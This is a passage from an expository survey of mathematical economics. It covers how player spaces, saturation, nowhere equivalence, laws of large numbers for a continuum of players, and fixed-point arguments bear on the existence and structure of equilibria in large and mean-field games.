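The two-road game in which driver i's payoffs are i times a common payoff function has the milder defect that some of its equilibrium distributions do not come from any profile. This led Khan and colleagues to ask how much of the correspondence between named players and distributions holds on an arbitrary atomless player space.

An equilibrium distribution is *symmetric* if players with the same characteristics take the same action. Each symmetric equilibrium distribution comes from a profile in every game with the right distribution of characteristics, because each player can take the action assigned to their characteristics. If the sets of traits and actions are countable, every equilibrium distribution has at least the same joint distribution of traits and actions as some equilibrium profile. Khan and colleagues prove that countability is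 also necessary for this to hold in general.

For any equilibrium distribution and any atomless player space, we can assign payoff functions to the players so that some profile realises the distribution. In the two-road game, for instance, we get the even split by giving each payoff function to two players and sending them over different roads. But this changes the game, and the right assignment depends on which equilibrium distribution we want. A stronger requirement is that every assignment with the same distribution of characteristics has a profile that realises the equilibrium distribution. In *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, Khan and colleagues prove that when no single characteristic has positive mass, the unit interval satisfies this requirement exactly for the symmetric equilibrium distributions.

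### Countable action sets

The oldest way to avoid the counterexamples keeps the unit interval as the player space and restricts actions to a countable compact set. Let ν be the population distribution of actions in some equilibrium distribution, and let W_a be the group of players for whom action a is a best response to ν. For any finite set D of actions, the players with a best response in D make up at least a share ν(D) of the population, since the equilibrium distribution places that much mass on them. An infinite version of the marriage lemma, due to Béla Bollobás and Nicholas Varopoulos, then gives disjoint groups V_a, each contained in W_a, with sizes exactly ν({a}). If the players in each V_a choose a, the population distribution is ν and almost every player plays a best response.

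With uncountably many actions, the size condition may be trivial. In the street game, each address has mass zero under the uniform distribution, so groups of size zero would satisfy the condition for every action, even though they would not add up to a population.

### Loeb spaces and saturated spaces

The next repair replaces the unit interval of players with players numbered 1, 2, …, N, where N is an infinitely large even number from nonstandard analysis, a rigorous theory of infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. The size of a group is its share of N, rounded to the nearest ordinary real number. In 1975 Peter Loeb showed how to extend such a rule to a countably additive measure, and here the resulting measure is atomless. Suppose player j wants to live at distance j/N from the station, again rounded to an ordinary number. The even-numbered players can take the positive side and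 the odd-numbered players the negative side, just as in the finite games. This works because the even-numbered players form a measurable group that contains half of every interval of labels, which no measurable group on the unit interval can do.

Khan and Sun proved in 1999 that every game with a compact metric action set and continuous payoffs has a pure equilibrium when the player space is an atomless Loeb space. Loeb spaces also let us translate exact results for the continuum into approximate results for large finite populations, and back.

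It later emerged that only one property of Loeb spaces matters for existence. An atomless player space is *saturated* if it has the following property. Let g be any measurable function on the space, such as the one that gives each player a payoff function, and let τ be any joint distribution whose first part is the distribution of g. Then there is a measurable function f on the same space such that the pair (g, f) has distribution τ. (Both functions take values in complete separable metric spaces.)

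Existence now follows. Mas-Colell's theorem gives an equilibrium distribution, and saturation gives a profile that induces it, so that profile is an equilibrium.

Every saturated player space guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game. Keisler and Sun (2009) proved in *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary* that for every other atomless player space, some game has no pure equilibrium. He and Sun (2018) report in *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* that this remains true even if all the games share one particular uncountable compact metric action set, such as the unit interval.

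A space is saturated exactly when no group of positive size is *countably generated*. A group is countably generated if we can obtain all its measurable subgroups from countably many of them by taking complements and countable unions and ignoring sets of size zero. The unit interval is not saturated, since the intervals with rational endpoints generate all its measurable subsets. Keisler (2025), in *Probability Theory with Continuous Model Theory*, lists products of uncountably many copies of [0, 1] among the saturated spaces. Each player in such a product has uncountably many independent labels. Payoff functions can depend on only countably many of them, so uncountably many remain to separate players who have the same payoff function.

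We can still label the players with the numbers from 0 to 1. Kakutani showed in 1944 that one can extend length to many more subsets of the interval and obtain a saturated space. The players and their payoffs stay the same, but more groups of players now have a size.

### Nowhere equivalence

Saturation is more than most applications need. A unit square of players with area as the measure is countably generated, so it is not saturated. But suppose player (i, t) has the payoff function of player i in the street game, whatever t is. Then the players with t below 1/2 can take the positive side and the others the negative side, which makes the population distribution uniform.

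He and colleagues identified what the square has and the interval lacks. Let 𝒯 be the collection of all measurable groups of players, and ℱ the smaller collection of groups that we can define by characteristics alone. Then 𝒯 is *nowhere equivalent* to ℱ if every group D of positive size has a measurable subgroup D₀ such that

λ(D₀ △ (D ∩ E)) > 0 for every E in ℱ,

where △ stands for the set of players who belong to exactly one of the two groups. In words, however we choose D, characteristics are not enough to pick out all its subgroups. Players with the same characteristics can still be told apart, and so they can act differently.

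In the original street game a player's label and payoff function carry the same information, so 𝒯 and ℱ coincide and the condition fails. It also fails in the doubled game. Let D be the set of players below 1/2. Within D no two players have the same payoff function, so characteristics define every subgroup. Having two players per payoff function was enough for a uniform population, but it would not be enough to put one third of the players at each distance on the positive side, because a pair can only split in the proportions 0, 1/2 and 1.

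When countably many groups generate ℱ, the condition holds exactly when there is a second label, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of characteristics. In the square, t is such a label. It allows two identical players to live on different sides of the station, but it doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it gives neither player a reason to prefer their own side.

The main theorem of He and colleagues for games states that, for such ℱ, the following are equivalent:

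- 𝒯 is nowhere equivalent to ℱ.
- Any two games with the same distribution of characteristics have the same set of equilibrium population distributions.
- Every game has a pure equilibrium.
- If finite games converge to a continuum game and the population distributions in their equilibria converge, the limit is an equilibrium population distribution of the continuum game.

Here the continuum games are those whose traits and payoff functions we can describe using only groups in ℱ, while strategy profiles may use all the groups in 𝒯. Nowhere equivalence also guarantees that we can turn every mixed profile into a pure one with the same joint distribution of characteristics and actions, so it prevents all the failures described above.

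The condition is necessary for equilibria to exist in every game of the class, but an individual game can violate it and still have equilibria, as the street game does. In their original proof of necessity, He and colleagues used a sequence of games with different action sets, which left open whether games with a single action set would suffice. He and Sun showed that they do, for any uncountable compact metric action set. A player space is saturated if and only if its measurable groups are nowhere equivalent to every countably generated smaller collection.

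One application is Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's model of labour coercion, in which producers with different productivities choose how much output to aim for and how much to spend on guns. They proved that an equilibrium distribution exists, but their analysis uses pure strategies throughout. Wei He and colleagues obtain a pure equilibrium by enlarging the collection of measurable groups of producers. He and colleagues also warn that replacing each player with a continuum of copies, as the square does, may be inappropriate if characteristics are meant to capture what is peculiar to an individual.

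The assumption that ℱ is countably generated restricts the traits that a model can include. Otsuka (2025), in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation*, drops this assumption and proves that nowhere equivalence is sufficient for a pure equilibrium when traits come from any measurable space. A player's trait can then be the player's own name, so payoffs may depend on which players take which actions. Nowhere equivalence is not necessary in general. On a saturated space without traits, every game has a pure equilibrium even if payoff functions may use every measurable group, but the condition fails in that case because no collection is nowhere equivalent to itself. Otsuka leaves open whether the condition is necessary when traits are names.

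### Can existence theorems rank the formulations?

It is tempting to conclude that distributions and saturated spaces are better models than the unit interval because their existence theorems cover more games. Carmona and Podczeck reject this inference. They fix an action set, which need not be compact, and a class of bounded continuous payoff functions, and prove three equivalences about games with payoffs in that class. Leaving aside some conditions that keep actions within a compact set, they are as follows:

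- All continuum games have an equilibrium distribution if and only if, for every ε > 0, all sufficiently large finite games have a pure profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The finite games must draw their payoffs from an equicontinuous family, meaning that there is a common bound on how sharply payoffs react to small changes.
- All continuum games have an equilibrium distribution if and only if all games on saturated player spaces have an equilibrium profile.
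- Equilibrium distributions exist when we restrict players to any closed set of actions if and only if equilibrium profiles exist on the unit interval when we restrict players to any finite set of actions.

If the action set were compact, all these statements would be true and their equivalence trivial. Carmona and Podczeck allow non-compact sets so that the statements can also be false, in which case they all are. They prove the equivalence by converting one kind of equilibrium into another. For example, to get from a continuum to n players with m actions, they assign players to actions in the right proportions. Rounding affects at most m players, so it changes each action's share by at most m/n.

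The ε is necessary in the finite games. Suppose the number of players n is a multiple of four, and half of them want to be in the minority on one of two roads while the other half want to be in the majority. If the roads are equally full, each majority-seeker has one more of the other players on the opposite road and gains 1/(n − 1) by switching. If the roads are not equally full, at least one minority-seeker is on the fuller road and would gain by switching. So there is never an exact pure equilibrium, but the gain from switching at the even split vanishes as n grows. Without a common bound on how sensitive payoffs are, we could multiply the payoffs in each game by a large enough number to keep the gain from shrinking.

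Carmona and Podczeck hold that each theorem needs a stronger hypothesis or gives a weaker conclusion in exchange for its generality. The theorem for saturated spaces, for example, allows uncountably many actions and still gives an equilibrium profile, but it needs a richer set of groups of players. For existence, they regard the choice between the theorems as "a matter of taste and convenience".

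That argument is sound, but it settles only existence. The street game and its doubled version both have equilibria, so no existence theorem distinguishes them, yet only one has an equilibrium with a uniform population. The theorem of He and colleagues is about which equilibria a given player space allows. A modeller who wants to know how crowded each part of the street can be can work with distributions, or keep the unit interval and restrict addresses to a fine grid. A modeller who wants to name the residents at each address, or to treat the continuum's equilibria as limits of equilibria of finite games, has to choose the player space more carefully.

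## Independent choices by a continuum of players

Many models with a continuum of players assume that each player draws independently at random and that the realised shares in the population equal the probabilities. In a simplified version of an example from *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2021), drivers choose between a highway that always takes half an hour and a shortcut that takes r + 1/3 hours when a share r of drivers uses it. The two are equally fast when r = 1/6. If every driver rolls a die and takes the shortcut on a one, and exactly a sixth of them roll a one, nobody wants to change roads afterwards, so the drivers' choices form a pure equilibrium without any coordination.

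With n drivers, the share of ones has standard deviation √(5/(36n)), which is about 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 drivers. By the ordinary law of large numbers, this share converges to 1/6 as n grows, but that law does not cover a population that is a continuum from the start. Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables*, asked whether a similar law exists for a continuum, and Mark Feldman and Christian Gilles raised the same question that year. Economists had relied on such a law informally for at least a decade. The probabilist Joseph Doob had described the mathematical difficulty in 1937.

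### A coin for every point of the interval

Each driver i in [0, 1] tosses a fair coin, and an outcome ω assigns heads or tails to each driver. The usual construction, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, starts with probabilities for events that depend on finitely many coins and extends them to a larger collection of events, each of which depends on at most countably many coins.

Whether the drivers who toss heads form a measurable group depends on the whole collection of coins. Given any non-empty event, we can set the coins it leaves free to tails, which makes the group measurable, or set them so that the group is not measurable. Every non-empty event therefore contains outcomes of both kinds, so the construction assigns no probability to the statement that the group is measurable.

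We can extend the probabilities to cover this statement, but different extensions give different answers. Every non-empty event also contains outcomes in which the group of heads has size 1/2 and outcomes in which it has size 9/10. One extension therefore makes the share of heads 1/2 with probability one, and another makes it 9/10, although the coins are fair and independent in both. Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, note that for any function we choose, some extension makes almost every outcome agree with it for almost all players. Hammond (2023), in *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables*, argues that the pattern of outcomes is almost surely not measurable. This does not hold in general, because it fails under both of the extensions above.

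Even the extension that makes the total share 1/2 cannot make the law hold for every group of drivers. We would want this if, for example, drivers care about the traffic from their own suburb. Berti, Gori and Rigo (2011) give a short proof in *A note on the absurd law of large numbers in economics*. Suppose that for each group, with probability one, half the members toss heads. There are only countably many intervals with rational endpoints, so with probability one this holds for all of them at once. In any outcome where it does, the set of drivers who toss heads contains half of every such interval, which is impossible for a measurable set, as in the street game.

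### Why a richer player space is not enough

A saturated player space contains groups that take up half of every interval. But to relate each player's probabilities to the realised shares, we also need to treat the draws as a single function g(i, ω) of the player and the outcome, and average it over both. On the ordinary product space, measurable sets are built from countably many rectangles, each pairing a group of players with an event. When the draws are random and independent across players, g is not measurable on this space, whatever the player space is.

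Hammond and Sun prove this in *Joint Measurability and the One-way Fubini Property* by showing that almost every draw would have to be independent of itself. The argument for coins is as follows.

- Fix an event D. Since the coins are independent, the squares of their correlations with D sum to at most one (Bessel's inequality). So at most countably many coins are correlated with D.
- Suppose the set of pairs (i, ω) in which driver i tosses heads is measurable on the product space. We can then build it from countably many rectangles, which involve countably many events D₁, D₂, and so on. For each i, the event that i tosses heads is therefore a combination of these events.
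- Apply the first step to every finite combination of D₁, D₂, and so on. There are countably many, so all but countably many drivers have coins that are independent of everything we can build from these events.
- For those drivers, the event of tossing heads is independent of itself. Its probability p satisfies p = p², so p is 0 or 1.

Almost every coin thus has a fixed outcome. The proof uses only the fact that countable groups of players have size zero, which also holds in saturated spaces.

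### The exact law of large numbers

Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, solved the problem by adding measurable sets to the product space. Fubini's theorem allows us to average a function on the ordinary product over outcomes first and then over players, or in the opposite order, with the same result. A *Fubini extension* is a larger probability space on the same pairs (i, ω) that preserves this property. Write λ for the measure on the player space I, P for the probability on the set Ω of outcomes, and Q for the probability on the enlarged product. Every Q-integrable function h must satisfy

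∫ h dQ = ∫_I ( ∫_Ω h(i, ω) dP ) dλ = ∫_Ω ( ∫_I h(i, ω) dλ ) dP,

and the inner integrals must exist for almost every player and almost every outcome.

Fubini's property rules out arbitrary extensions of the ordinary product. Let C be the set of pairs in which driver i tosses heads. Hammond and Sun show that we can add C to the ordinary product and give it any measure between 0 and 1, even if every coin is fair. Under Fubini's property, C must have measure 1/2, because each driver tosses heads with probability 1/2.

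The draws are *essentially pairwise independent* if, for almost every player i, the draw of i is independent of the draw of almost every player j. A Fubini extension is *rich* if it carries such a family of draws in which almost every draw is uniform on [0, 1]. Uniform draws can generate all other distributions. For example, a driver can take the shortcut with probability 1/6 by taking it when the draw is below 1/6.

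The exact law of large numbers states that a family of draws measurable on a Fubini extension is essentially pairwise independent if and only if, for every group S of positive size, the realised distribution of draws in S equals, with probability one, the average of its members' individual distributions.

To see why independence implies this, let X_i be 5/6 if driver i rolls a one and −1/6 otherwise, so that its expected value is zero. By Fubini's property, the variance of the average of X_i over S equals the average covariance between X_i and X_j over all pairs of drivers i and j in S. In a group of n drivers, only the n pairs that match a driver with themselves have nonzero covariance, so the variance is 5/(36n). In the continuum, almost every pair has covariance zero, so the variance is zero.

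The exceptional outcomes may differ from one group S to another. On the interval, countably many groups determine all the others, so we can discard the exceptional outcomes for all groups together. No countable collection of groups determines all the others on a player space that has a rich Fubini extension, so the argument of Berti and colleagues does not apply here. For example, after the dice are rolled, the drivers who rolled a one form a group in which everybody rolled a one. This does not contradict the law, since we chose the group by looking at the outcome.

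The exact law also justifies the use of dice in the traffic example. More generally, suppose there are finitely many actions and each player's mixed strategy is optimal against the average of everybody's mixed strategies. If the players randomise independently, the realised population distribution equals this average with probability one, and almost every player's realised action is a best response to it. Without the law, it is not clear that Schmeidler's mixed equilibria describe players who actually randomise. Pascoa had pointed out that an equilibrium in which we average the mixed strategies may differ from one in which a continuum of players randomises independently, and *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers* (1998) takes up this problem.

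### Which player spaces allow it

Sun obtained the first rich Fubini extensions from Loeb spaces. In *On existence of rich Fubini extensions*, Podczeck (2008) proved that every saturated player space has a rich Fubini extension with some space of outcomes, and that both spaces must be saturated. This rules out the unit interval with its usual measurable sets, but we can still use the numbers from 0 to 1 as players if we extend Lebesgue measure to more sets of players.

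Sun and Zhang constructed such an extension. They start with a space K from Sun's work whose members k have independent uniform draws. For each k, they choose a set C_k of players so that these sets are disjoint, together cover [0, 1], and each meet every group of positive length. All players in C_k receive the draw of k. Each player i has two labels, the number i and the index k of the set that contains i. A group is measurable in the extension if it can be defined by a measurable condition on both labels, and its size is the measure of that condition under the product of length and the measure on K. Every interval keeps its length. Players in the same C_k share a draw, but each C_k has size zero, so the draws are still essentially pairwise independent.

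Podczeck shows that any saturated extension of Lebesgue measure would work equally well as the player space. But a given player space may not work with every space of outcomes. If the continuum hypothesis is true, any two saturated spaces have a rich Fubini extension, but the standard axioms of set theory alone are not enough to prove that every such pair has one.

### Shapley's objection

Shapley originally objected that Schmeidler's model leaves payoffs undefined when the players' choices do not form a measurable function. *Noncooperative Exchange With a Continuum of Traders* (Dubey and Shapley, 1977) discusses the measurability of choices in a game between traders. A related objection, based on Lusin's theorem, is that measurability makes players with neighbouring labels act nearly alike.

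We saw that independent coin tosses are incompatible with the usual measurable sets however we arrange the labels, so the objection cannot be dismissed as an artefact of which labels are close together. Sun's framework resolves this part of the objection. On the extension that Sun and Zhang constructed, independent tosses almost surely give a measurable profile in which half of the drivers in any particular interval have heads, so neighbours need not act alike. Shapley's original point still stands, because players who choose in some other way may produce a non-measurable profile, for which the model does not specify payoffs.

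Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid non-measurable profiles by using a finitely additive measure that gives every group of players a size. They require that, for every ε > 0, we can divide the players into finitely many groups, each smaller than ε. Any group then has a subgroup of any desired proportion.

Exact equilibria are then no longer guaranteed, as shown by the game with numbered drivers, where driver t gets 1/t − s on the bridge and s − 1/t on the old road. Letting players randomise does not help in general. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that M. Ali Khan, Lei Qiao, Kali Rath and Yeneng Sun found a similar game with no equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies. Their 2020 equivalence theorem implies that some game lacks an exact equilibrium whenever countable additivity fails.

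Approximate equilibria still exist when there are finitely many actions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a profile in which almost no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Players can have very different preferences, but the result requires a common bound on how sharply their payoffs respond to the population distribution. For example, if there are n actions and each payoff is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, weighted by the shares of players taking each action, then a change of size d in the distribution changes no payoff by more than √n · d.

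In the proof, players choose exact best responses to slightly wrong beliefs. In the numbered-driver game, such beliefs can support the approximate equilibrium in which everybody takes the old road. If driver t believes that a share slightly above 1/t takes the bridge, the old road is that driver's best choice, and for large t this belief is almost correct.

### Discrete large games

A finitely additive measure also simplifies the law of large numbers. Suppose that drivers 1, 2, 3, and so on roll independent fair dice, and that the size of a group is its long-run share of the drivers. By the ordinary strong law, the group that rolls a one then makes up exactly a sixth of the population with probability 1.

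Al-Najjar (2004), in *Aggregation and the Law of Large Numbers in Large Economies*, developed a model of this kind with countably many agents and a uniform, finitely additive distribution, in which the law of large numbers holds on all subintervals. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2019), in *An Abstract Law of Large Numbers*, later showed more generally that a strong law holds for any atomless finitely additive measure on the players, as long as the realised average is a measurable function of the outcome.

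Al-Najjar (2008), in *Large games and the law of large numbers*, applied the idea to games. The players form a dense countable grid, and any assignment of mixed actions to players is a valid strategy profile. Almost every realisation of a mixed equilibrium is a pure equilibrium. Al-Najjar also used these games to approximate large finite ones, but Tolvanen and Soultanis (2012), in *A correction to "Large games and the law of large numbers"*, found an error in the proof of one theorem and replaced the theorem with two slightly weaker versions.

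Al-Najjar's definition of equilibrium requires a single profile to be an approximate equilibrium for every ε. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that such a profile may not exist outside the class of games that Al-Najjar studied. They change the numbered-driver game so that when s = 0, the bridge is worth 1 and the old road 1/t. Almost every driver is then on the old road, and drivers with large t would gain nearly 1 by switching. If s is positive, drivers with large t who are on the bridge would gain nearly 2s by leaving it. A profile with s = ε/2 is therefore an approximate equilibrium for that ε, but not for much smaller ones.

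Berti and colleagues instead make the probability over outcomes finitely additive and keep the usual measure on the players. Independent fair coins can then have a share of heads of exactly 1/2 in every group, even on the ordinary interval. But their theorem equally allows a share of 9/10 in every group with fair coins, so it gives no reason to expect 1/2.

### Do all games have equilibria?

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, let players use finitely additive mixed strategies. They prove that an equilibrium exists for any set of players and any action sets, provided each player's payoff is a bounded function of all players' actions. The proof requires no topological or measurability assumptions. The result covers games with a continuum of players, and also the numbered-driver game, which has no equilibrium in the usual sense.

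Both results can be true because, under a finitely additive probability over profiles, the share of drivers on the bridge need not match the drivers' individual probabilities of taking it. For each n, let driver 1 take the bridge, drivers 2 to n take the old road, and every second driver after n take the bridge. Half the drivers are then on the bridge for every n. As n grows, these profiles have a limit that is a finitely additive probability. Under this limit, each driver other than driver 1 takes the old road with probability one, but half of all drivers are on the bridge with probability one. Nobody can gain by deviating, because at s = 1/2 driver 1 prefers the bridge, driver 2 is indifferent and all others prefer the old road. The limit therefore satisfies optimality but violates consistency, since the drivers' own strategies would leave the bridge almost empty.

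The theorem therefore does not restore exact equilibria in the sense we need for a continuum. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe report only preliminary results on how the theorem relates to Schmeidler's games. To apply it, one must first extend the measure on the players to all groups of players. This can be done in many ways, and they consider how much the equilibria depend on which extension is chosen to be a central question. They have been studying this with Mas-Colell's joint distributions, for which the details of the player space matter less.

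### One representative player

Most work on mean-field games avoids these problems by modelling a single player with random characteristics and shocks, who responds optimally to a conjectured population distribution. In equilibrium, the probability distribution of the player's own action or state equals the conjectured one. There is no continuum of draws, so the question of whether they form a measurable function does not arise.

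For example, suppose each firm in an industry has one machine. Each month, a working machine breaks down with probability 0.1, and a broken one is repaired with probability q, which the firm chooses. Repairs are less worthwhile when more rival machines are working, and if a share m of them is working, the firm's best choice is q = 0.9 − 0.8m. In the long run, a single machine works with probability q/(q + 0.1). Setting this equal to m gives m = 0.75 and q = 0.3. With a continuum of named firms, we would need an exact law of large numbers to conclude that three quarters of the machines are working, but with a representative firm we would not, because m is by definition the probability that its machine works.

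In one-shot games, this condition is the same as Mas-Colell's. An equilibrium distribution is the joint distribution of the characteristics and action of a player picked at random. Truman Bewley took a similar approach to a large economy in 1986, defining aggregate consumption as the population average of expected consumption. Hammond similarly suggests interpreting an integral over a continuum of independent draws as the limit of sample averages when players are picked at random from the interval, one after another. The sample is countable, so the ordinary strong law applies, and the limit is the average of the players' expected values. Hammond and Sun's one-way Fubini property, which requires only that we can average over outcomes first and then players, also fixes the distribution for a randomly picked player without making the realised pattern measurable.

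If a shock hits all players at once, the representative player's distribution, conditional on that shock, must match the population's. In either case, the equality between one player's probabilities and the population's shares is an assumption of the model. Justifying it requires showing that large finite populations of independent players approximately satisfy it.

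## Existence proofs for games played over time

In a game played over time, players' actions today affect the population distribution tomorrow. Proving existence still means finding a fixed point of the best-response map, but a best response now solves a control problem. Most of the work is showing that this solution depends continuously on the conjectured distribution and that the population cannot drift out of every compact set.

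### A stationary population

In the discrete-time game of Light and Weintraub, each player has a state x in a set X. In each period the player chooses an action a from a set Γ(x) and receives a payoff u(x, a, ν), where ν is the distribution of states in the population. The player's next state is w(x, a, ν, ζ), where ζ is a random shock that takes the value ζ_j with probability p_j, independently across players. Players discount future payoffs by a factor β between 0 and 1.

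For example, suppose a firm in state x can produce q(x) and invests a at a cost of d per unit. If the price P depends on total output, the firm's profit is P(∫ q dν) q(x) − d·a. Its state in the next period is ((1 − δ)x + k(a))ζ, where δ is the rate at which capacity wears out and k(a) is what the investment adds.

Suppose a player expects ν to stay the same forever. The value V(x, ν) of being in state x then satisfies the *Bellman equation*

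V(x, ν) = max over a in Γ(x) of { u(x, a, ν) + β Σ_j p_j V(w(x, a, ν, ζ_j), ν) }.

The player weighs today's payoff against the discounted expected value of tomorrow's state. Suppose that in each state exactly one action, g(x, ν), attains the maximum. The *transition kernel* Q(x, ν, B) is the probability that a player who is in state x and takes this action will be in the set B in the next period. Averaging over the population gives the map

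(Φν)(B) = ∫ Q(x, ν, B) dν(x).

Φν is the distribution one period later if the population starts at ν and everybody acts as though the distribution will stay at ν. If Φν = ν, this assumption is correct, so g and ν form a mean-field equilibrium.

In the earlier machine example, a working machine breaks down with probability 0.1, and a firm repairs a broken one with probability 0.9 − 0.8m when it expects a share m of machines to be working. The map is therefore Φ(m) = 0.9m + (0.9 − 0.8m)(1 − m). If half the machines are working, 70 per cent will be working a month later. The only fixed point between 0 and 1 is m = 0.75.

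### Light and Weintraub's existence theorem

The theorem assumes that X is a compact metric space, that u is bounded and continuous, that w is continuous, and that Γ(x) is compact and varies continuously with x. It also assumes that the optimal strategy is unique for every ν. An equilibrium then exists. The proof uses *Schauder's theorem*, in the general form due to Andrey Tychonoff: if K is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space, every continuous map from K to itself has a fixed point. (The space of signed measures with weak convergence is locally convex and Hausdorff.)

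Here K is the set of all probability distributions on X. It is convex, and it is compact under weak convergence because X is compact. It remains only to show that Φ is continuous, and the proof has three steps.

- The value function is continuous. If we put any continuous function in place of V on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, the result is again continuous. Repeating this produces a sequence of continuous functions that converges uniformly to V.
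- The optimal strategy is continuous. If x_n converges to x and ν_n to ν, any limit point of the optimal actions g(x_n, ν_n) is optimal for x and ν, because everything in the Bellman equation is continuous. The only such action is g(x, ν), so g(x_n, ν_n) converges to it.
- Φ is continuous. Suppose ν_n converges weakly to ν, and let h be a continuous function on X. The average of h under Φν_n is ∫ k_n dν_n, where k_n(x) is the expected value of h in the next period for a player who is now in state x and responds to ν_n. Weak convergence by itself covers only a fixed integrand, and k_n changes with n. But w and g are continuous and X is compact, so k_n converges uniformly to the corresponding function k for ν, and the averages converge to ∫ k dν.

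The optimal strategy is unique if, for example, X is a convex set of vectors, u is increasing in x, concave in (x, a) and strictly concave in a, and w is increasing in x and concave in (x, a). The feasible sets Γ(x) must also be convex and expand as x rises. The value function is then concave in x, so the expression maximised in the Bellman equation is strictly concave in a and has one maximiser.

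Players may also differ in a fixed type θ, drawn from a finite set. We can treat (x, θ) as the state, with θ constant over time. Φ preserves the share of each type, so the argument applies to the set of distributions with the given type shares.

### Several optimal strategies

Suppose a firm with a broken machine can choose between a basic service, which repairs it with probability 0.1, and a premium service, which repairs it with probability 0.9. The premium service is worth its price if fewer than 75 per cent of all machines are working, and firms are indifferent at exactly 75 per cent. If every firm buys the premium service, 90 per cent of machines work in the long run, which is too many to justify the price. If every firm buys the basic service, only half work, so the premium service would be better. There is therefore no equilibrium in which all firms follow the same pure strategy.

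At m = 0.75 both services are optimal, and they lead to shares of 0.9 and 0.7 in the next month. No pure strategy produces a share in between, so the best-response map does not have convex values. In a one-shot game, identical players could split between two best responses. The dynamic definition rules this out because it requires all players to use the same strategy.

Randomised strategies restore convexity. If each firm with a broken machine buys the premium service with probability 1/4, it repairs the machine with probability 0.3, and 75 per cent of machines work in the long run.

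Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, prove that this works in general when players randomise over finitely many actions and states are points on an integer grid. Their best-response map takes ν to all the *invariant* distributions of strategies that are optimal against ν, meaning those that the strategy reproduces from one period to the next. Suppose ν₁ and ν₂ are two such distributions, belonging to strategies that choose action a in state x with probabilities r₁(a|x) and r₂(a|x). To obtain the average θν₁ + (1 − θ)ν₂, let players choose a in state x with probability

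r(a|x) = [θν₁(x) r₁(a|x) + (1 − θ)ν₂(x) r₂(a|x)] / [θν₁(x) + (1 − θ)ν₂(x)].

This strategy uses only optimal actions. The flows between states are weighted sums of the flows under the two original strategies, so the averaged distribution is invariant. In the example, we get a share of 0.75 by giving weight 5/8 to the outcome with 90 per cent working and 3/8 to the outcome with 50 per cent working. The first outcome then contributes a mass of 1/16 of broken machines and the second contributes 3/16, so the formula gives the premium service a probability of 1/4, as before.

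Describing behaviour by the joint distribution of states and actions in each period also shows the convexity. Guo and Laurière (2026) call this distribution an occupation measure in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*. For a fixed path of population distributions, the expected payoff and the constraints that link one period to the next are linear in this measure. The control problem is therefore a linear programme, so its solutions form a convex set. Dividing the mass on each action by the total mass in the state recovers a randomised strategy, as in the formula above.

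### Unbounded states

Jovanovic and Rosenthal's 1988 existence theorem, like that of Light and Weintraub, requires a compact state space. But many models of industry have no natural upper limit on a firm's quality or size. Suppose quality takes the values 0, 1, 2, and so on. In each period it rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability q, except that it cannot fall below 0. If p < q, the invariant distribution is geometric with ratio p/q. If p ≥ q, no invariant distribution exists, because firms spread out over ever higher levels.

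Adlakha and colleagues give conditions on payoffs and transitions that keep players' states from growing without bound. At high states, moving up further must add almost nothing to a player's payoff, so players invest little there. When investment is small, a high enough state must tend to fall. Together, these conditions bound the moments Σ_x |x|^p ν(x) of every distribution ν that optimal play can produce, which gives the compact convex set that Kakutani's theorem requires.

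In one of their examples, a firm of quality x earns revenue proportional to (x + 1)^θ, divided by the population average of the same expression. The first condition holds if θ < 1, since the revenue from an extra unit of quality then falls towards zero as x grows. In another example, firms' costs fall as they gain experience from production, and an equilibrium exists if experience tends to decline at high levels unless a firm produces more than is profitable in the short run. Where returns increase with size, an equilibrium of this kind may not exist, and the authors expect a few large firms to dominate. They prove that their conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

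### Continuous time and two coupled equations

Now let time run continuously from 0 to T, and let the population distribution ν_t change along the way. Suppose a player's position moves according to

dX_t = α_t dt + σ dW_t,

where α_t is the velocity the player chooses and W is a Brownian motion (continuous random movement), independent across players. The player maximises the expected value of

∫₀ᵀ ( F(X_t, ν_t) − ½|α_t|² ) dt + G(X_T, ν_T).

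F could be low in crowded places, for example, and G could reward players for ending up near a particular destination.

Fix a path of distributions, and let V(t, x) be the highest expected payoff from time t onwards for a player at x. Applying the Bellman equation to a very short period and expanding V to first order in its length gives

−∂_t V = F(x, ν_t) + max_a { a·∇V − ½|a|² } + (σ²/2) ΔV.

The maximum is at a = ∇V, so the player moves in the direction in which value rises fastest, at a speed equal to the slope. Substituting this gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*

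−∂_t V = F(x, ν_t) + ½|∇V|² + (σ²/2) ΔV, with V(T, x) = G(x, ν_T).

The left-hand side is the rate at which value falls as time passes at a fixed position. F is the payoff the player collects at that position. The term ½|∇V|² is the gain from moving, net of its cost. The last term is the effect of the random shocks, which help a player where V curves upwards, because a lucky shock there gains more than an unlucky one loses.

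If everybody moves with velocity ∇V, the density of the population follows the *Fokker–Planck equation*

∂_t ν = −div(ν∇V) + (σ²/2) Δν, with ν₀ given.

Here −div(ν∇V) is the net inflow at a point from players' chosen movements, and the last term describes how the shocks spread the population out. We know the value at the final time and the distribution at the initial time, so the first equation runs backwards in time and the second forwards. Each equation contains the solution of the other, so we cannot solve the system by stepping through time in one direction. Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*, writes the system for a much larger class of games, in which players' actions and the population distribution may also affect the size of the shocks.

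We guess a path of distributions, solve the first equation for V, and then solve the second equation with the resulting velocities to get a new path. An equilibrium is a path that this procedure returns unchanged. Repeating the procedure may not lead to an equilibrium, as we saw with drivers who respond to yesterday's traffic, so the existence proof uses Schauder's theorem instead.

### Estimates that give compactness

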